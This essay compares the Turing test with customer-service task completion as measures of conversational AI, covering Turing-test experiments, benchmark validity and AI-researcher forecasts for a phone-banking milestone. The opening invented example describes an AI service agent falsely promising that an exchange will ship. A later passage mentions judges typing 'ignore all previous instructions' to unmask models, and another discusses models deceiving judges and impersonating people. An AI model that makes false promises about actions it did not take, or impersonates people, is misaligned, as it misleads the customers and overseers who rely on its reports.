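# Customer service as a test of conversational AI, compared with the Turing test

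## Passing for a person and getting a task done

In the Turing test, a judge converses in text and must tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", and it remains the best-known test of conversational AI. Customer service provides another test, now that companies use AI systems to handle requests such as changing a booking or replacing a parcel. A system does well on this test if it completes the request, within the company's rules, each time a customer makes it. The same conversation can count as a success on one test and a failure on the other.

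In an invented case, a customer writes to a shoe shop on 5 April, asking to exchange boots that pinch for the next size up. The boots arrived on 3 March, and the shop allows exchanges within 30 days of delivery, so the period ended on 2 April. The shop's AI system replies sympathetically, makes a small joke about the boots, and promises that the larger pair will ship the next day. They won't ship, because the rules forbid the exchange and the system hasn't changed the order record.

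A judge in a Turing test could reasonably answer "person", because the tone is right, a kind shop assistant might well overlook three days, and the transcript doesn't show that the promise is empty. Someone grading the conversation as customer service would compare the dates with the rule, open the order record, and fail the system on both checks. If the system had instead replied flatly that the exchange period ended on 2 April and offered to pass the conversation to a member of staff, many judges would call it a machine, but its answer would be right even if the customer left annoyed.

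### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game whose outcome anyone could count. Answering the original question requires defining "machine" and "think". If common usage determines their meanings, a Gallup poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper, he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

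Turing's imitation game starts with three people: a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Both type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator will now be wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman.

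Turing chose a text-only channel to separate physical from intellectual capacities, so that a machine would not lose for lacking a face. The hidden players may brag as much as they like, he wrote, but "the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations". This is fair in the game, but it leaves out the main job of customer service, which is to carry out the task the customer needs done.

One of Turing's own sample exchanges shows how far apart the two standards are. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after a pause of about 30 seconds the player answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error at that point, and it does the player no harm in the game, because he expected people to be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. On a customer's bill, the same error would be a mistake of a hundred pounds. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing also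 permitted the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

That broadcast contained a different version of the game, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. Turing saw that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time, which would be a weakness of this version. In an earlier version, from 1948, the players only play chess. By "the Turing test", people usually mean the three-player game of 1950. Proudfoot describes all three versions in her 2024 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

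People often misread two numbers associated with Turing's imitation game, five minutes and 70%. Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast about the progress of computing, and he set no time limit or number of rounds for the game. In 1952 he said that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to stand a chance with "no questions barred", which is hard to reconcile with reading his forecast for 2000 as the definition of a pass. The organisers of a 2014 contest at the University of Reading nevertheless read it that way, and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, call this a misinterpretation.

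Researchers still disagree about what should count as a pass. Some require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. Others go back to Turing's wording and compare the machine's results with those of a man imitating a woman. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 rounds of each game, with no time limit. When a man imitated a woman, interrogators identified him in 16 rounds, or 43%, which is statistically no different from guessing, so a 50% benchmark looks like a reasonable substitute for running that game. The time limit may matter more. Interrogators facing the machine took about 14 minutes on average to decide, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes. The machine, an older OpenAI language model called GPT-4-Turbo, fooled one interrogator in 37. Later models have passed a three-player test.

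### What a service agent consists of

Task-oriented dialogue is conversation held to get something done, such as changing a booking. Engineers traditionally built systems for this as a chain of separate components. One worked out what the customer meant, another kept track of the details so far, and another phrased the reply. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that engineers have to train each component independently and that mistakes in one spread to the next. If the first component misread an order number, the rest would be dealing with another customer's order.

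A single general-purpose large language model, trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can now do the work of the whole chain, though the older layout survives. *clem:todd* (2025), a framework for benchmarking dialogue systems, covers both. It includes a design in which one model runs the conversation and acts on the company's systems, and designs that use a language model for each separate step of detecting the request, extracting its details, managing the dialogue and writing the response.

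A service agent in the present sense is the AI system that talks to the customer and can act on company records. It has four parts:

- a language model, which reads the conversation and writes the next message;
- a policy, the company's written rules on what the agent may and may not do;
- tools, which are small programs that look up or change records;
- a route to a human agent, meaning a person who does the same job.

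In simplified form, the model in the boots example receives the customer's message along with the policy. It then writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format, to look up the order. Ordinary software carries out the lookup and returns the record, including the delivery date. The model should then apply the 30-day rule to that date. If the customer had written in March, the model should have made a second tool call to enter the exchange in the database. Because the customer wrote in April, it should refuse the exchange or escalate, which means handing the conversation to a human agent.

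The model produces only text. Software acts on that text when it is a tool call, but not when it is a message such as "Your new boots will ship tomorrow", however convincing the customer finds it. A service agent can therefore announce an exchange that never happened even when no component has crashed, and the only way to find out is to check the records.

The route to a human agent is easy to neglect. In TechTarget's *Do customer service chatbots need to pass the Turing test?*, an old trade-press article, Rémy Claret of the contact-centre software company Genesys warned about customers "trapped in fully automated interactions with no way out". Claret wanted the human agent to receive the context along with the customer. Kevin McMahon, a consultant, asked in the same article what a company gains from a chatbot that convinces customers it is human but cannot resolve their issues. These are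 the opinions of people who sell software and advice, and they date from a time when a researcher quoted in the article thought convincing general conversation was at least five years away. McMahon's question is still relevant because it applies even more to a system that really is convincing.

Builders of dialogue systems were measuring outcomes long before language models. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, a framework from AT&T Labs for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, proposed this score:

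Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success: how well the details conveyed in the conversation match the ones that should have been, corrected for chance agreement. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs to misunderstandings, and N puts everything on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings. In the worked example, which uses made-up data, a train-timetable system that confirms every detail succeeds more often than another system (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but gets a lower score, because repairs weigh about twice as heavily as success in predicting satisfaction. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), a survey, describes most evaluation studies in the field as following this framework. This is a problem in the boots example, because a customer who has just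 heard that the larger pair is coming is satisfied, and the formula has no term for the shop's policy.

### Validity and four claims

A test is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers want to measure things, like personality, that they cannot observe directly. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI and argue that validity depends on both the test and the claim drawn from its result. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it reasons like a human expert would require much more additional evidence than claiming that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the first claim goes much further beyond the result. A test that fails to support a grand claim may still support a modest one.

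Test makers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scoring rules. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing the benchmarks gave any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. Results on one common test of social bias tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than they tracked other bias benchmarks. The study left out tasks with more than one turn, so it offers no direct evidence about tests of conversation, but it does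 give good reason not to assume that a test measures what its name suggests.

A good result in a test of conversational AI might support any of four claims:

1. The system seems human.
2. The system is generally intelligent.
3. The system completes tasks.
4. The system is worth deploying.

A Turing test directly measures whether a system seems human by counting how often judges mistake it for a person. The result holds for similar judges who talk for about as long to a system given the same instructions.

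General intelligence is much further off, and the argument about it is mostly philosophical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether a machine can do well in the game from the conceptual question of what we should conclude if it does. Turing treated success as enough to show thinking, though a thinking machine might also fail. His readers disagree about why success is enough. On one reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On another, success is evidence that the machine has something like the relevant features of a thinking brain. On a third, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as a thinking thing. Critics reply that the game captures only the outward signs of thought, and that an imaginary machine with a vast table of stored answers could pass. Some defenders answer that no such table could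 work in the actual world. How hard the judge probes seems to matter most. A machine can get through five minutes of small talk on surface manner much more easily than a long game with a suspicious interrogator, so passing the short conversation is weaker evidence.

Task completion can also be observed, and benchmarks such as τ-bench measure it by checking the records a service agent leaves. How far the result generalizes depends on which tasks, which customers and how many repetitions the test included. Correctly refusing one request about a pair of boots is weak evidence of how an agent will handle the next hundred requests. A high score also does not establish general intelligence, since a cash machine completes its task almost every time. Beerud Sheth, who ran the chatbot company Gupshup, used that comparison in the TechTarget article to argue that a chatbot can be useful without imitating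 human conversation.

Whether a system is worth deploying depends on facts outside the conversation: its cost, how well human agents do the same work, how customers behave once they know they are talking to a machine, and who pays when it makes a false promise. A system that handles 95 of 100 requests correctly may still do more harm than good if the other five errors are serious. One that handles only 60 might be worth having if it reliably passes the rest to human agents.

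*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces validation to what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The eight cases that follow range from a modern Turing test to a tribunal's ruling on a chatbot's mistake. Each is assessed by which of the four claims its evidence supports.

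## A Turing test that language models passed

The best evidence that a machine can pass for a person in text comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The two cognitive scientists did the work at the University of California San Diego and posted a first version in March 2025. PNAS published the full version in May 2026, adding an experiment with conversations three times as long.

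Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system on a split screen. The system's replies arrived after a short delay that grew with their length, so that speed alone wouldn't give it away. The judge then picked which one was the person, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. Participants played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The first group was 126 psychology undergraduates at the university, and the second was 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and a typical game had eight messages.

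The machine contestants were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Every language model received the rules of the game, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person, in this case a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these two models because they had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

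A system's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it, rather than the real person, as the human, so random guessing would give an average win rate of 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
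| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The undergraduates were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang and lunch spots, but most of them still picked GPT-4.5 as the human. GPT-4o scored only 21%, but it never received the persona prompt in this study. When it had one in an earlier and easier version of the game, judges took it for a human 77% of the time.

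Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific and chats that always lasted the full 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired the older model. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. GPT-5's lead over the real people was only marginally significant. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but the model and the time limit had both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

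### Failing to find a difference

Passing this test means that judges did no better than chance, which is hard to prove. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford pointed out that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. A chance score could mean that there is no difference between person and machine, or that the judges didn't look hard enough to find one.

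Whether a machine passes can depend on the number of games. Suppose it wins 45% of them. If judges were only guessing, its win rate over n games would scatter around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. For 100 games, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and about 95% of results would fall between 40% and 60%. The machine passes, because 45% is well inside that range. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% more than a third of the time. For 1,000 games, the standard error is 1.6 points and the range shrinks to 47–53%. The machine is just as convincing but now fails, because 45% is outside the range and guessing would produce such a result less than once in 500 tries.

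Something very close to this happened in the study. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, or 45%, which is not significantly below chance and so counts as a pass. GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt won 32 of 76 games on Prolific, or 42%, which is also not significantly below chance because there were so few games. Both results would have been clear failures if the same rates had held over ten times as many games. To show that a machine is level with people, a researcher would have to state beforehand how small a gap counts as none, then run enough games to rule out a bigger one. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400 games.

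Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to deal with this problem. If judges could pick out the person against an obviously weaker opponent, they weren't all guessing. They did so in 77% of games, but many could still have been guessing. If all of the 23% of verdicts that were wrong were random guesses, and such guesses are right half the time, then as many as 46% of the verdicts were guesses.

A win rate well above 50% is much stronger evidence than one near 50%. Bored judges who choose at random pull every system's win rate towards 50%, which can let a weak system pass but can't produce a rate of 73%. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of 254 games, more than seven standard errors above the 127 or so expected from guessing. Even if 46% of the verdicts were random guesses, the rest must have gone to GPT-4.5 more than nine times in ten, so those judges noticed a difference between the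 two contestants but drew the wrong conclusion about which was human.

Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never outperform humans at this game unless the experimenters ran it badly. Jones and Bergen have a more convincing explanation. Judges compare each contestant with their own idea of how people and machines write. Real people vary in how well they fit a judge's idea of how people write, and a machine can fit it better than most of them. The human contestants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

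### What the judges went by

The judges mostly chatted. They made small talk about the contestant's day or job in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked knowledge and reasoning questions, the kind Turing expected, in only 12%. Some judges wrote that they could just tell, but the most common reasons for their verdicts were about style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase (27%), and about how the conversation went, such as a contestant who kept avoiding questions (23%).

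Verdicts that cited a lack of knowledge as a sign of a human were among the most accurate. One judge, for example, chose a contestant who "didn't know something that any AI should know". A machine that knows a great deal therefore has to hide it to pass the test, whereas a customer service agent that pretends not to know a delivery date has failed at its job.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. It gave the model a shy, slang-using character to play but did not add to its knowledge or reasoning skill. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants, although it is far more capable by any ordinary measure. This is strong evidence that the win rate depends mostly on manner rather than general intelligence.

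Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the pass, because every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some instructions, and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They seem right about the pass, but the basic instructions already stated the goal of the game, and the models couldn't work out for themselves how to reach it. "They have the ability to appear human-like," Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, but perhaps less ability to figure out what that would take. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

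### Judges who are easily fooled

ELIZA's 23% raises an old worry that people see a mind in simple programs. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. It looks for trigger words and repeats the user's own sentences with the pronouns swapped, yet people credited it with understanding. Researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect, and fooling judges who are prone to it proves little.

The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-style contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, illustrated this worry. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber refereed the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum, and criticised it scathingly in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges talked for about seven minutes each with six programs and two people. The organisers knew that no program could pass Turing's original test, so they confined each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges any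 "trickery or guile". The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation". It applied ELIZA's methods poorly, producing phrases like "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?", yet five of the ten judges thought it was human. Three judges thought that one of the people, a woman who knew a lot about Shakespeare, was a computer.

Shieber thought the winner had found a clever loophole, since talking nonsense doesn't expose a program that is presented as whimsical. He named the trick "PARRY's finesse", after a 1970s program that played a paranoid patient, which gave it an excuse for any strange reply. Later entrants kept using it. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, even after the organisers dropped the limits on topic, a program posing as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island won in 1998, having come a close second the year before to a program with strong views on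 Bill Clinton.

The persona in the 2025 experiment seems similar to these characters, since a shy teenager who writes in slang also has an excuse for short answers and gaps in knowledge. Jones and Bergen reply that such tricks can't win a three-player game on their own. The judge compares the machine with a real person, and a machine that reaches 50% has to seem more human than that person half the time. Their transcripts also complicate the claim that judges were gullible. Many who chose ELIZA reasoned, from an outdated idea of what machines are like, that an AI wouldn't be so sarcastic or rude.

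The same thing happened on a far larger scale in *Human or Not?*, an online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with one hidden partner at a time and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). AI21 Labs, the company behind the game, gave its bots names, jobs, spelling mistakes and a simulated typing speed, and some bots left the chat when a player was offensive. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot.

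Jannai and colleagues describe 60% as not much higher than chance, but a rate that high over millions of games leaves no doubt that players could tell the difference to some extent. The bots passed for human 40% of the time, compared with 73% for actual humans. In an earlier two-player study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, but they took real humans for humans more often. A two-player score means little without the score for real humans, a comparison that the three-player game builds in.

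In the online game, players who were rude or vulgar convinced their human partners that they were human 87% of the time, compared with 69% for very polite players. Vulgar bots were also harder to detect than the average bot. Tuning a customer service agent to do well at this game would therefore encourage it to be vulgar with customers.

### Human likeness as a goal for engineers

Hayes and Ford made a broader version of this complaint long before language models. They argued that to win, a machine has to keep track of the impression it is making and hide any talent that people lack, so builders who aim at the test will produce "an artificial con artist". One Loebner winner was designed to mistype words and then backspace to correct them at human speed. Nobody needs software that imitates people in this way, since people are already plentiful and the most useful programs are often valuable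 because they are unlike people.

They compared AI to flight. For centuries inventors copied birds, and progress came when engineers stopped imitating them and worked separately on lift, power and control. An aeroplane still can't land on a branch, but nobody considers that a failure. The service agent supports their argument. Customers benefit if it reads an order record in a second, answers at three in the morning and explains the returns policy repeatedly without tiring, but each of these would show a judge that it was a machine.

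They also objected that the game allows no partial credit, because a machine either convinces the judge or doesn't. Newer experiments partly address this, since a win rate over many games can show that one system is closer to passing than another. But the win rate still measures resemblance to a human, and a developer who raises it has no guarantee of having made anything more useful.

### The case for harder tests

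Defenders of the Turing test reasonably answer the charge that it is shallow by pointing out that the judge may ask anything. A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks can leak into a model's training data or reward a shortcut that its designers didn't foresee. A judge can change the subject, return to an evasive answer and press on whatever looks weak. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) went further and argued that a rigorous judge could expose any computer that hadn't experienced the world as people do, by asking questions that draw on associations people build up over a lifetime without noticing. For instance, the judge might ask how well a made-up word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. Yet in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) concluded that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them.

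Some judges do probe like this, and it works. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the result, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one commenter described opening with "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The AI answered eight and stuck to it when challenged, while the human correctly answered nine and sounded annoyed. In the experiments, the most accurate judges typed something bizarre or told the contestant to ignore all previous instructions. The first Loebner contest had banned this kind of probing, and when Shieber asked the winner how to unmask his program, the winner suggested typing gibberish at it.

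People can ask anything in the test, but most don't use that freedom, and the test is only as demanding as the person asking. Rahimov and colleagues therefore want to change the conditions. They compared a simple test, a two-minute chat with one partner who was always an AI, with an enhanced one. The enhanced test lasted five minutes and had two parallel chats, a quiz to weed out inattentive participants, and a bonus for both humans if the judge answered correctly. The language models that passed the simple test failed the enhanced one. Several conditions changed at once, so it is hard to say which caused the difference, but the bonus and clear roles are plausible candidates. Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for correct answers, and their participants switched between judging and being judged.

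The persona-prompted models still passed in 15-minute games, and the number of messages in a game had no effect on judges' accuracy. These results weaken the suggestion from Temtsin and colleagues' untimed games, which GPT-4-Turbo nearly always lost, that short time limits had helped the models. Judges who knew more about language models weren't more accurate in these experiments, but none of the groups consisted of specialists, so it remains unclear whether experts would do better. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting some, and also trying conversations of an hour or more.

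Speech is harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken dialogue, people correctly identified conversations between a human and a machine about 84% of the time. Text results seem to carry over to at least one smaller language, since *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, in a game where participants could ask anything.

Rahimov and colleagues would also let future judges ask for real work, such as placing an online order or building a website. This would make the test much more informative, but it would also change what it measures. A judge who asked for an order would naturally check whether it had been placed, and the result wouldn't depend on who seems human.

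### Impersonation

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) proposed a newer game, the Personal Imitation Game, in which an impostor imitates a particular person and a judge who knows that person has to tell them apart. The machine imitated one of the researchers, using a ten-year archive of about 434,000 messages, a personality questionnaire and a short autobiography. The judges were his friends, who didn't know that an AI might be involved.

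When the machine competed with a friend who was also imitating him, judges chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the man himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues note. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from 40% to 89%. The judges didn't demonstrably beat chance when every player was human either (17 of 30), and the study had no deliberately weak impostor like ELIZA for comparison. A near-even split might therefore mean that the machine is a good mimic, or that ten minutes of chat about rescuing an elephant isn't enough to recognise anyone. The judges' remarks are more informative. Several found the imitation overdone, with too many emojis and "Yo bruh" used three times. Still, only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

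Together, the experiments show that a language model with a suitable persona prompt can impersonate a stranger in a text chat of five to fifteen minutes. Ordinary judges can't reliably pick it out, even when they know that one of their two chat partners is a machine. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and the ability is worrying because people could use it to run scams or spread propaganda.

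Jones and Bergen also suggest that such systems could undetectably replace people in parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. Their results support the claim that the systems could go undetected, but are much weaker evidence that they could replace people, because no contestant had a job to do. Shieber had already distinguished domains from tasks when explaining why restricting the Loebner contest to one topic made it no more useful. He wrote that finance is a domain, whereas withdrawing money from a bank account is a task. Researchers could measure success at such a task without asking a lay judge for an opinion, and they were already doing so in 1994.

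## Phone banking as a milestone in surveys of AI researchers

Two well-known proposals would replace the Turing test with paid work. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the first in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass his employment test, programs must do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Nobody has to hire the programs to test them, because they can take the exams that qualify people for those jobs.

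The fraction in Nilsson's proposal supplies the partial credit that Hayes and Ford found missing from the Turing test, and a program gains nothing by making typing mistakes like a person. But an exam written for people leaves out whatever can be taken for granted in people. A bank that quizzes applicants on its products doesn't check whether they would make up a customer's balance, because hardly any applicant would. A language model could get full marks on the quiz and still make up a balance. Nilsson's proposal also doesn't define acceptable work, which is most of what a customer-service test has to do.

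Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the other proposal in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). Someone gives an AI system $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to find a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and sell the goods, with only a few steps needing human approval. Passing requires a long series of real actions, so fluent conversation alone isn't enough.

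The weakness is that the amount of money made also depends on luck. A single bet at fair odds of nine to one turns $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten, so a developer who ran ten copies that each placed this bet would have a 65% chance of at least one pass. Suleyman's test would need rules about the number of attempts, the amount of human help, and the treatment of customers, since a shop that ignores refund requests reaches $1 million sooner.

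Phone banking, a narrow kind of paid work, was one of 32 tasks in a 2016 survey of AI researchers described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI progress. She and others asked researchers about the same task again in 2022 and 2023.

### What the wording requires

To reach the milestone, an AI system has to serve a bank's customers by phone as well as its human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans". The system must also cope with all sorts of one-off tasks. The survey gives two examples: a caller who needs a new card, and one who needs part of the bank's website explained.

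The phone banking milestone compares the system with human operators but doesn't specify which ones. Other milestones in the survey were more specific. The laundry milestone named the median employee of a clothing store, and the translation milestone named a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. Phone banking operators range from trainees in their first week to people with 20 years' experience, and a system could easily outperform the trainees but not the experienced operators. The wording also doesn't make clear whether "as well" refers to accuracy, speed or both.

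The one-off tasks make the milestone much harder than it looks. If nine calls in ten were about balances and lost cards, a system that handled only those would do well on average but still fail, because human operators can handle the tenth too. The two examples also differ in how easily success can be checked. Anyone with access to the bank's database can check whether a card was ordered, but not whether a customer understood an explanation of the website.

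The annoyance clause is unusual and, I would argue, the best part of the wording.

The clause about annoyance rules out a system that completes every request but makes callers repeat their account number five times. The standard is relative, so a machine may be as annoying as a human operator. But annoyance depends on more than the quality of the service. As with the boots, a correct refusal can annoy a caller more than a false promise, so the clause works only alongside the requirement to do the job as well as an operator. The wording leaves unclear how to judge a system that makes fewer mistakes than people but annoys callers slightly more.

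The milestone does not require the system to pass for a person, and it omits cost. Respondents to the same survey also estimated when machines could do whole occupations "better and more cheaply" than people, but the phone-banking question covered only the task. The 2017 paper labels the milestone "Telephone Banking Operator", which makes it look like a forecast about a job. In notes on AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace warns against this kind of confusion, because machines should be able to do a narrow task earlier than an occupation with a similar name.

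Finally, respondents had to forecast when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. The milestone can therefore be met before the system exists, even if no lab chooses to build it and no bank ever wants it.

### Three rounds of forecasts

The 2016 survey went to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 researchers replied. Each saw only a few of the tasks, so the phone-banking forecast is based on answers from 31 people.

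Grace and her collaborators asked the question in two ways. About half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Their median answers for phone banking were 3, 6 and 10 years. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their medians were 40%, 75% and 99%. Both groups thus gave a forecast for 2026, which was 90% in the first group and 40% in the second.

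Roughly 15 people answered each form of the question, so some of that gap may be chance, but the wording affected other tasks too. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought AI would more likely than not be able to do either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on the question. Phone banking is one of the twelve tasks that met this threshold under only one form of the question.

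To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three answers, where t is the number of years from the survey. They averaged the curves of all n people and found the time at which the average reached one half:

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t) = 0.5

This gave 8.2 years for phone banking, or the second half of 2024. The figure is less precise than it looks because it is a compromise between two groups who would have disagreed about it.

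| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that phone banking is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those contacted) | 2022 when asked for a date; 2024 with both questions combined |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2027 when asked for a date |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | within ten years, with both questions combined |

The response figures for the middle row come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the date comes from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay comparing the first two surveys. In the six years between those surveys, the forecast for phone banking went from six years away to five. Alexander suspects that many respondents name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task of medium difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. The typical forecast date across all 32 tasks moved three years later, and the date for phone banking moved five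 years later, so phone banking fits his suspicion better than most tasks do.

Other evidence also suggests that the 2022 forecasts were poor. Respondents predicted that AI would play poker at World Series level in 2027, although all three judges Alexander cites found that a program had reached that level in 2019. The 2016 forecasts had looked much better, with AI achieving as many tasks earlier than predicted as later.

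ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. The third, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two and collected around 250 estimates for each task. The forecast for phone banking moved 1.23 years earlier, but the confidence interval runs from 0.67 years later to 3.12 years earlier, so the change may be noise. The forecast for transcribing accented speech in a noisy room moved 2.74 years earlier, a statistically significant change. After ChatGPT's release, researchers' expectations seem to have changed more clearly about understanding callers than about serving them.

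Over the longer term, forecasts moved in the other direction. In the journal version of the paper, published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. A separate survey in 2019 recontacted the original respondents, which would be the cleanest way to see whether people had changed their minds. But Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, could match only 49 of them, too few to track changes in the forecasts for any single task.

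### Whether a machine has met it

Alexander graded the milestones in 2023 and marked phone banking as not yet achieved, though he called such grading "hard and subjective". Patrick Levermore also found the full list hard to grade. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), he judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. He changed his mind about two of them two days later, according to an edited copy of the post.

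The word "feasible" causes much of the trouble. Although a working system proves that a task is feasible, the lack of a known one is weak evidence that it isn't, because a lab may have built one privately or never tried. Levermore therefore counted only what labs had publicly achieved, and accepted that this would probably miss some successes.

Systems have improved greatly since those verdicts. As of late 2026, it seems more likely than not that a leading lab could build a phone-banking system of the required standard within a year, since AI agents already complete much longer and more technical work. This judgement is weakest for the odd requests and the annoyance clause. Benchmarks now measure how often agents complete banking tasks (τ³-bench) and spoken requests (τ-Voice), but their customers are simulated, so they can't measure how much an agent would annoy real ones.

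Confirming that the milestone has been met would take an experiment that its wording doesn't specify. A bank could randomly assign incoming calls to human operators or the machine, check the records afterwards, and ask callers how annoyed they were. It would first have to choose which operators to use, what to ask callers, and how large a difference to ignore. Suppose that operators annoy 10% of callers and the bank will tolerate 12% from the machine. If the machine is exactly as annoying as the operators, the bank needs about 2,800 calls on each side for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than two percentage points, at the usual 5% error rate. A request that turns up once in a thousand calls would then reach the machine about three times, which is too few to judge how it handles that request.

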